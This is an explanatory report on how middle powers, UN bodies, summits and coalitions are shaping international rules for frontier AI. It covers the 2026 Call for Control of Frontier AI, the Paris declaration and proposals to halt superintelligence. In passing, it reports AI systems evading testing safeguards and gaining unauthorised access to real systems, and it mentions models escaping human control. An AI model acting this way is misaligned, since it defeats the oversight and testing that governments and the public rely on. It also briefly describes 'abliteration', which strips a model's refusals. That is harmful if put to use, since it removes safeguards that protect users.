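# Middle powers and the international governance of advanced AI, and what a sceptical government does to shared rules

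## Middle powers, the bodies that write AI rules, and how they decide

The international governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, institutions and technical standards through which governments try to manage AI systems whose effects cross borders. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that most of these models come from the United States and China, while their risks reach every country. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. American and Chinese companies also run more than 90 percent of the data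 centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to United Nations figures that Camelli and de Mooij (2026) cite in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and more than 150 countries have no such centre.

Every other government has to live with models that it did not build and whose makers it usually cannot license or tax. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, but the images can appear wherever people use the model. Many of these governments look to international agreements and standards for some influence over developers. Others, including some large and mid-sized ones, doubt that shared rules on AI should exist.

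### Two meanings of "middle power"

Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces the term "middle power" to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero, who placed a class of states between the great and the small. Patrick's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) describes how Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. Scholars of international relations still don't agree on a definition or on which states qualify. Some go by capability, such as population and GDP, and others by conduct, such as building coalitions, brokering deals and putting effort into international institutions. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, finds it easier to describe middle powers by what they are not: they cannot impose their preferences on the world, but they have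 enough diplomatic weight to influence particular fields.

Patrick concedes that the conduct test has a weakness, which is that it judges a government's character, and governments like to make that judgement about themselves. A test of capability alone would in principle include most of the G20 group of large economies, other than the United States and China. Several of those countries would refuse the label anyway. India sees itself as a future great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging", and France and the United Kingdom are former great powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

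In writing on AI, the term has a narrower meaning. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model where it is developed, but it matters as a market, supplier, regulator or negotiator. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, reserves the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues, whose study compares the AI rules of twenty such jurisdictions, drop the wealth condition because it would exclude places whose rules have consequences. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample.

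Canada and France are borderline cases under this definition. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models (Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France). To decide whether that makes them frontier countries, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By outside estimates, neither company had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026, so both countries stay in the middle group. This classification depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and a single larger training run could change it.

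South Korea is more clearly a middle power than its five notable models suggest, because a model can be notable without being at the frontier. Kenya shows how much the AI sense of "middle power" can differ from the traditional one. It scores 3.42 on a composite of economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and similar factors, the lowest of the twenty jurisdictions, against 8.15 for France, and few scholars of international relations would class it with Canada. It qualifies in the AI sense through its regulatory activity and regional influence. The European Union can reasonably be treated as a middle power in AI even though it is not a state, because it writes binding law for 27 states and negotiates in its own name.

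### Who writes the rules

No organisation has overall responsibility for AI. Most of the bodies that deal with it are older and also work on many other issues, but a few were created specifically for AI. The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and have moved between hosts since. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) started work in November 2024 as a group of government technical bodies for evaluation, the systematic testing of what models can do and how they behave. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days. Both deal only with non-military AI.

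| Body | Who sits there | What it produces | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Resolutions, mostly recommendations | Consensus where possible, otherwise majority vote |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Resolutions that can bind all UN members | Nine votes, with a veto for each permanent member |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | An annual report that prescribes no policy | The Assembly appoints the experts, who agree their own text |
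| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | A summary by two co-chairs | No negotiated text |
| AI summits | Governments and others whom the host invites | Declarations and voluntary initiatives | Opt-in signature |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Statements by leaders and ministers | Consensus |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Leaders' declarations | Consensus, by convention |
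| Council of Europe | 46 European states, plus outside states in some negotiations | Treaties | Negotiated text, then opt-in signature and ratification |
| Network of evaluation institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing | Agreement among the institutes |
| ISO/IEC (the two main international standards organisations) | One national standards body per country | Technical standards | Ballot of national bodies |
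| ITU (the UN telecommunications agency) | 194 states, with companies taking part in technical work | Telecommunications standards and work programmes | Consensus in practice, with votes possible |

A middle power's influence depends a good deal on which of these bodies it can join. France has the widest access of the five test cases, with a veto in the Security Council and seats in the G7, the G20 and the evaluation network. Canada has the same seats but no veto. South Korea belongs to the G20 and the network, and Kenya only to the network. Neither is in the G7, although France invited the leaders of both to the June 2026 summit at Évian (Malay Mail, 2026). The EU sits in the G7, the G20 and the network, but it has no vote in the General Assembly or in ISO, where the French and German standards bodies vote separately.

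Many countries have even less. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that existing international AI initiatives leave out. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped write its AI treaty. By Schwab and colleagues' count, five were Latin American, the rest were wealthy OECD members, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

### Four ways of deciding

Under a consensus rule, no state has to vote for a text, but any participating state can block it by formally objecting, even if all the others want it. The prospect of an objection can therefore be enough to make drafters soften the wording.

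The G20 has applied the consensus rule flexibly. At the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, Argentina under President Javier Milei dissented from several decisions, including a proposed tax on billionaires, but agreed to record its disagreement and let the declaration through. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, described this as a move to "sufficient consensus". A year later the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit, and President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa announced that all 18 countries present had agreed on a declaration. Devex, a development news outlet, took the view that Ramaphosa had abruptly changed the rules. Argentina, which attended, said that it did not endorse the text, according to the Morning Star. An objector's power under consensus thus depends partly on whether it attends and partly on whether it is willing to formally block a decision.

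Very large groups of states can also reach consensus when the text commits them to little. At the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 member states agreed on priorities that included AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

When a body decides by majority vote, a lone objector cannot block the decision. The United States was close to being a lone objector in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel. Its representative asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member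 scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* noted. The margin somewhat overstates the support, since 72 of the 193 members did not vote. By calling the vote, the United States put its dissent on the public record and ended the appearance of unanimity that had existed since the Assembly passed the resolution creating the Panel without a vote six months earlier. Mexico, and Uruguay on behalf of the developing countries' bloc, said they regretted the call for a vote.

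The Security Council also votes, but any of its five permanent members can defeat a resolution by voting against it. This gives each of them more power than consensus gives an ordinary state, because the other members cannot get around a veto by meeting without the objector or noting its dissent.

An opt-in agreement commits only the states that sign it. A state that refuses cannot block the agreement for the others, but it can bargain over the text. A declaration on frontier AI carries more weight with the signature of a country where frontier developers are based, so that country can ask for changes in return for signing.

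States can also opt in clause by clause, so full parties to the same treaty can have rather different obligations. The Council of Europe's treaty obliges its parties to address risks from private companies' AI, but lets each one declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, its main law on AI. The Dutch government's treaty database lists these declarations under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

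ISO and IEC use the last method, a ballot of national standards bodies. Each country has one vote, cast by its standards body, which in some countries is a private organisation such as the American National Standards Institute. A draft needs a large majority to pass, so no single body can block it, but a group can. Committees of experts, many of whom work for companies, settle most of the content before the ballot. A government that wants to change a standard does better to have people on the committee than to rely on the vote.

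### Declarations, treaties and technical standards

A declaration states shared intentions and creates no legal duties. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, the main product of the February 2026 summit in India, is typical. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed it, and that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Fortune (2026) found mixed feelings among those who had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI.

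A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it, and only once enough of them have done so. A state first signs to signal its intention, then ratifies, often with its parliament's approval, to make the commitment binding. The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Canada has signed. France takes part only through the EU, and neither South Korea nor Kenya is on the list.

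A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to measure, test, document or manage something. Companies follow it voluntarily until a law or contract refers to it. It can then matter more than a treaty because it is much more exact. For example, where a treaty may require states to assess the risks of AI, a standard can specify which test to run and how to record the result. The evaluation network produces guidance that no one has to follow, though a later standard could include it. Its first guidance document, finished in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capability, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

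### The forms that scepticism takes

A government is sceptical if it states doubt about, or opposition to, shared international rules on AI, whatever its reasons and whether or not the doubt is sound. Both middle powers and superpowers can be sceptical, and the same government can act quite differently in different bodies. The United States voted against the UN Panel in the same month that it signed the New Delhi Declaration, and it belongs to the evaluation network.

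A sceptical government's bluntest option is to stay away. Before the Johannesburg G20, the United States demanded that the meeting issue no formal declaration, the South African Mail & Guardian reported, and then boycotted it. The other members issued one anyway. Patrick treats this as part of a pattern in 2025, when UN meetings on development finance, the oceans and climate also reached agreements without the United States. None of those meetings was about AI, and the United States may be harder to do without on AI than on a subject like the oceans, because it hosts most frontier developers.

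A state that votes no at least puts its reasons on the record. In the debate on the Panel, the American representative invoked sovereignty, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. A state can also decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A state that stays outside an agreement others have joined is called a holdout.

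It is much harder to tell when a government has weakened a text before signing it, because the bargaining usually happens in private. The June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, for example, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. By July the text expressly limited the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and that wording stayed in the final resolution. The change narrowed the mandate, but the wording alone does not show which delegation asked for it or whether that delegation was sceptical.

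The New Delhi Declaration needs to be interpreted with similar care. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) took the American signature as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. Washington may have negotiated a weaker text, or the hosts may have written it loosely from the start to attract signatures. Determining which happened would require the drafts and the negotiators' own accounts.

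Finally, a government can sign a treaty and then not ratify it. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, and has not ratified it under President Trump. This may reflect scepticism, but the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Norway have not ratified it either, and Norway chose to extend the treaty's principles to private companies. A missing ratification can result from a slow legislature as easily as from a change in policy, so it is evidence of scepticism only alongside what the government says and does elsewhere.

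## The case for a middle-power coalition that sets rules now

Supporters of a middle-power coalition want countries without frontier developers to agree on rules for frontier AI now, and to let Washington and Beijing join later. Their starting point is that the risks cross borders. The treaty proposal *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* cites deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over autonomous systems, and concludes that governments may be unable to protect their citizens unless they cooperate. Cyberattacks already spread across borders. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, cites a 2017 worm that disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide.

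Supporters also doubt that the superpowers will act in time. Official talks between the United States and China on AI safety stopped in 2024, and the two governments agreed to reopen them only in May 2026, according to Chatham House. An executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June asks American developers to let government agencies test their models before release, but compliance is voluntary. International meetings were frequent, though. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 session with AI executives at Évian, the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva and two ITU gatherings within about six weeks, while China prepared its own conference. The reopened talks are some evidence that the superpowers will act, though they may not produce rules.

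The last step in the argument, and the hardest to prove, is that if enough countries ask for the same tests and incident reports, a developer that sells in all of them may find it easier to comply everywhere than to argue with each one. A government that changes its mind later can then adopt rules that already work. This assumes that the coalition matters commercially to developers and that its members ask for the same things.

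In a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness. He said middle powers should therefore form coalitions, with different members for different problems, rather than wait for universal institutions to recover. On AI, he wanted to work with like-minded democracies so that countries would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. The coalition that Canada joined that September also included Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which fits his idea of changing membership better than his idea of like-minded democracies.

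### The September call

In the second week of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at the American developer Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. In response, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, the state would have stepped in (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Støre was already in close contact with other governments.

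On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). As grounds for acting now, the signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made a separate request of each of three groups:

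- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
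- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, described the signatories' statement as a demand for binding safety measures, but its wording is weaker. The signatories call for "mandatory" testing as part of protocols that companies develop themselves, and they do not say which law or authority would compel a company to test. Their most far-reaching proposal is for an institution, which they ask states only to explore.

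The list of signatories at the launch covers 20 countries and the European Commission, but news reports disagree about the number of countries. The list has 22 names because it includes both the president and the prime minister of Finland, as well as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) also counts 20 countries. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gave 22 leaders from 20 countries, which leaves von der Leyen's place in the count unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, a figure that would result from counting Finland twice.

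The signatories include Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa. Eight of the EU's 27 members signed in their own names. Brazil, Mexico and the rest of Latin America did not sign. Elgodjam (2026), in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, noted that France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India had not signed either, nor had the United States and China. Elgodjam rightly warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that the country wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency. Britain may therefore have preferred a process of its own.

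These absences matter more than the count because France, Britain, Japan and South Korea all belong to the network of evaluation institutes, so they have technical staff who could carry out the testing the Call asks for. The Call remained open to other leaders, and three of these four countries signed a related text within weeks.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 people in Paris and by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced a declaration that both governments and companies could sign.

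The published lists of signatories again differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The four civil-society signatories, each with a named representative, are LawZero (the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

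The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and has no civil-society list. According to Canada's page, the statement was open to new endorsements and still being updated, so the three extra governments probably joined late, although both pages date the signing to 9 November.

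The text itself also varies. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's version leaves out verification, which would let an outsider check a developer's promise. In September the signatories had wanted an international institution to make verification possible.

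The declaration contains three commitments. On evaluation, policymakers, researchers and developers agree to create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

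The commitment on responsibility is the most detailed. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits a model's internal parameters so that it no longer refuses requests. They don't promise any particular remedy, and they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

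The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs of either. Governments commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agree only to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation would help.

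The Paris text is more concrete than the September Call about what developers should do, but more cautious about institutions. It includes no international body and no capability thresholds. Support for the two texts overlaps only partly. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both, but the other 15 countries behind the Call, including Germany and Kenya, are on neither published list for Paris, and neither is the European Commission. France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris declaration, which cites the Call as part of its groundwork, but did not join the Call itself. South Korea signed neither text.

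### American companies without their government

The large American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

For supporters of a coalition, the company signatures are the most encouraging part of the outcome. A direct promise from a developer lets middle powers work with it without going through its home government. OpenAI, for example, needs no treaty to give an outside evaluator access to a model or to tell a foreign government about an incident. Washington's rejection of global AI governance therefore does not by itself prevent cooperation with the companies.

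However, the promise is weaker than it looks. In the commitment on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. For an American developer building models at home, the most obvious such authority is the US government, which has not signed. If it sets few standards, strict compliance requires little. If it restricts what developers may tell foreigners about a dangerous capability, American law will take priority over the Paris declaration. The coalition has gained some access to the developers, but their home government can change the terms.

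The absence of Google and Meta also makes a common evaluation framework less useful, because it would cover only some of the leading models. The companies that accept it may worry about giving an advantage to those that don't.

### Proposals to prevent superintelligence

Neither text would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI and the London AI company Conjecture, proposes a coalition that would. Its agreement is designed to keep everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

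The case for a coalition rests on a companion study of what happens without an agreement. In its scenario, the superpowers race for AI that would give them an overwhelming military advantage. One of them may win and dominate everyone else, a rival that expects to lose may attack first, or the developers may lose control of their systems. A middle power cannot win this race and has little say in how it ends, so it has a strong reason to prevent the race.

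The agreement would begin with whichever countries were willing to join. They would prohibit dangerous AI development at home and allow verification of their compliance. They would then restrict trade in AI inputs to put pressure on countries that continued dangerous development, and add wider economic sanctions as membership grew. As a last resort, members would treat a determined attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own security and respond collectively.

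This plan answers the complaint that middle powers only issue statements, but it depends on four assumptions. Superintelligence has to be close enough and dangerous enough to justify such measures. Outsiders have to be able to detect an attempt to build it. The coalition has to control something that the superpowers cannot quickly replace, and supporters of the plan point mainly to the supply chain for advanced chips. Finally, members have to stay together when a superpower retaliates against them one at a time. This last assumption may be the weakest, because many likely members depend on the United States for their defence. None of the governments that signed in September or November endorsed trade restrictions, let alone a collective response to another state's AI programme.

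Other ambitious proposals would have middle powers build advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Bengio and research institutes in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, calls on countries to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). This would give a coalition something to offer or withhold. It would also make it awkward for members to prohibit certain kinds of AI development, because they would have to decide how far their own project could go. Governments already combine building AI and limiting its risks in milder forms. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), for example, promises both work with international partners on a safe transition and stronger European AI capacity.

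### Coordination on cyber risk and testing

Chatham House makes a more modest case in a June 2026 article, which followed the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also received access, and the EU obtained an offer of access after talks, but most other governments had none.

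Chatham House says middle powers can either align with a superpower or coordinate with one another. It accepts that alignment has some merit, since the next large advance in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. But alignment does not guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis, and hosting data centres for an American company does little for the host country's cyber defences.

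The article recommends coordination through existing bodies and shared interests. The network of evaluation institutes could add crisis response to its technical work by sharing information about threats and supporting cross-border rapid-response teams. Governments could negotiate with developers as a bloc, because the companies need their customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid a system-wide failure. Switzerland, Singapore and the United Kingdom could host private channels for emergencies.

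This version requires much less of its members than a plan to stop superintelligence, and it doesn't need the superpowers' consent. But it conflicts with part of the case for setting rules now. Chatham House warns that middle powers "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis", because defences will take years to catch up with the threat. On this view, they urgently need to agree who calls whom when an attack begins. Rules on testing would still help, but mostly by helping governments learn what to prepare for.

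Chatham House returned to the subject in October with *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* After the Paris meeting, London wanted to take international AI norms to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would be a considerable change of method, because the two declarations were opt-in, whereas the United States, China or India could object to a stronger text in the G20. Britain would reach a much larger audience but might have to weaken the norms.

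### Whether texts that bind nobody can matter

Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* that experts in Norway described the September call as toothless, and that Professor Morten Goodwin said it had no real power. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA, which helped write the *Blueprint*, made the same complaint about the Paris declaration. Stanciuc's article pointed to the lack of shared risk limits. These critics think the texts give governments and companies credit for acting without requiring them to change anything, but they do not oppose international rules.

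The wording partly supports them. Developers agree to back independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by carrying on as before. Nobody is assigned to check compliance, and breaking a promise carries no penalty.

Supporters reply that voluntary commitments can lead to institutions and laws. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's announcement, governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes to share information about models and incidents. That agreement led to the present evaluation network. The Paris signatories now want the network to help make test results comparable. Leading developers also promised at Seoul to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Some published theirs late, but California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest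 developers to publish similar frameworks.

The Seoul examples show that commitments can harden, but they are weaker evidence that a coalition of middle powers could make this happen. The United States took part in the summit and belongs to the network, and the legislature that acted was in the state where several frontier developers are based. A coalition without the United States would have to achieve something similar with less help.

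Some signs would show that the Paris declaration was having an effect of its own. The public repository would contain results that companies had not already published elsewhere. A developer would delay or change a release because of what an outside evaluator found. A foreign government would learn of a serious incident from the company concerned before reading about it in the press. Signatory governments would pass laws on liability and open the promised channels for whistleblowers, which they can do without anyone else's agreement.

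Google and Meta are a rough comparison group. If the signatories began to disclose more than those two, the declaration would be a plausible reason. If disclosure rose equally at all the companies, it would be harder to tell whether the Paris format had spread or whether customers, investors and American regulators had pushed the whole industry to disclose more. Internal company documents or a regulator explicitly citing the format could help show which explanation is right.

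## The case for securing access and capability before global rules

Some analysts think middle powers are asking for rules too early. A country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces run on imported AI has little leverage over the companies that supply it or the governments that can stop the supply. On this view, it should first secure access to the best models, learn to use them well, prepare to withstand their misuse, and acquire something its suppliers need. It may then gain a say over the rules. If it doesn't, it will probably still be richer and harder to attack than if it had put the same effort into declarations.

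The US government's brief withdrawal of foreign access to leading American models in June 2026 made the case for securing access first more pressing. In November, Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, 2026) that American and Chinese dominance of AI would compound the problems of smaller nations that were already "dangerously dependent". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned an assumption behind Mark Carney's Davos speech, that middle powers can act together as a group. If they cannot, common rules are out of reach for now, and so are some of the joint industrial projects preferred by those who would secure access first.

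### Leicht's objection to regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes this case in detail in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He addresses AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy organisations that work mainly on catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. Many of them hope to use middle powers to influence AI development in the United States and China. Leicht counts national laws as part of this strategy, even laws that only set conditions for selling a model. He reasons that if a company has to change how it trains a model in order to sell it in an important market, the law in effect regulates development.

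He thinks the lever is weak. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective way to apply the AI Act, but doubts that Brussels could enforce it once it became a burden to developers, who could ask the US administration to step in. He is also unsure how much the European transparency duties add to those in California's Senate Bill 53.

Leicht is more critical of treaties. Campaigners at the UN have called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and some hope that governments will adopt them once the public becomes alarmed. Leicht replies that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He credits ControlAI and Conjecture with spelling out what it would take to force a superpower to stop, but objects that their plan has no way out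 once it begins and that any member could gain a great deal by defecting.

Leicht expects laws that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies to become less effective over time. They work best on the first attempt, when mid-level officials can negotiate them without much political attention. By the time politicians abroad notice, companies have built their compliance systems around them. He suggests that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded this way. AI rules now draw political attention from the start, because governments treat the technology as strategic and the US government watches who regulates American companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such rules.

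Leicht goes further and argues that the strategy does harm. In the United States, safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European ideas. By announcing that they want foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies, advocates have also made Washington more hostile to agreements that would have constrained those companies only incidentally. In their own countries, they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for a benefit to the whole world. Some have been reluctant to support European data centres or frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. Leicht thinks such positions reduce their influence on subjects where governments need their expertise.

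The claim that outside regulation is weak has better support than the claim that it is harmful. Leicht describes reputational damage but does not measure it, and American politicians had reasons to resist foreign technology rules before safety advocates took up such rules. The events of autumn 2026 only partly fit his account. He wrote that nobody had got far in persuading smaller governments to treat catastrophic risk as a national priority, and then the leaders of 20 countries signed the September Call. However, neither the Call nor the Paris declaration has yet placed a serious burden on a developer, which is when he expects Washington to intervene.

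### Adapting to models that others build

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers deal with the effects of AI models after release. Criminals may target their rich but poorly defended populations early. He argues that American officials who worry about misuse might regulate the models, whereas European officials can't do so effectively and would have to pay for defences. Europe's rearmament gives them a budget and a political reason to develop defensive technology. Middle powers are also more exposed to economic loss. If AI moves income from their workers to American companies, they cannot simply tax those companies and redistribute the money. He adds that a desperate country with a strong position in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development, which would be ruinous for itself and dangerous for everyone else.

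Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, expanded these ideas into a broader programme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). They argue that middle powers have lost the race to build frontier AI but can still compete, and even lead, in adapting their governments and economies to it. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. The programme addresses four problems: guaranteeing access to imported models, reforming public institutions, finding valuable bottlenecks in the AI economy, and supporting citizens as income moves from labour to capital and abroad to the countries that build AI.

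The most concrete proposals concern access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. For security-critical work, it recommends that they regularly practise switching to a fallback that runs in domestic data centres. It also advises governments to negotiate continued access with one another.

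Leicht would rather negotiate with the companies. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested that middle powers build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American developers. In return, the developers would have to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. If the US government then tried to cut off the country's access, the developers would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes much the same exchange and suggests that middle powers also buy shares in frontier developers once they are publicly traded.

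These deals would discourage a cut-off but could not rule one out. In June, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers but still had to obey its government. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra makes a more basic objection to proposals for Europe to offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centres in exchange for access. She expects closer integration with American developers to deepen Europe's dependence on them.

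*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that Britain and Canada combine expertise, resources and standards to put AI into practical use faster. Redistribution remains the least developed part of the programme. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he preferred corporate income tax to a tax on AI use, because taxing use would discourage the adoption he wants. But he saw no clean solution to the loss of revenue when income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital.

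### Paths to sovereign AI

A government that adapts to foreign AI still has to decide how much of the technology to control itself. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats sovereign AI as a strategy for influencing, developing and deploying the technology in line with national interests. A country can pursue this strategy without making every component.

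The paper recommends, among other approaches, specialising in part of the global supply chain. The Netherlands is the obvious example, because the most advanced chipmakers depend on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Specialising gives a country something to bargain with, though it may not fully control that asset. American export rules, for example, cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

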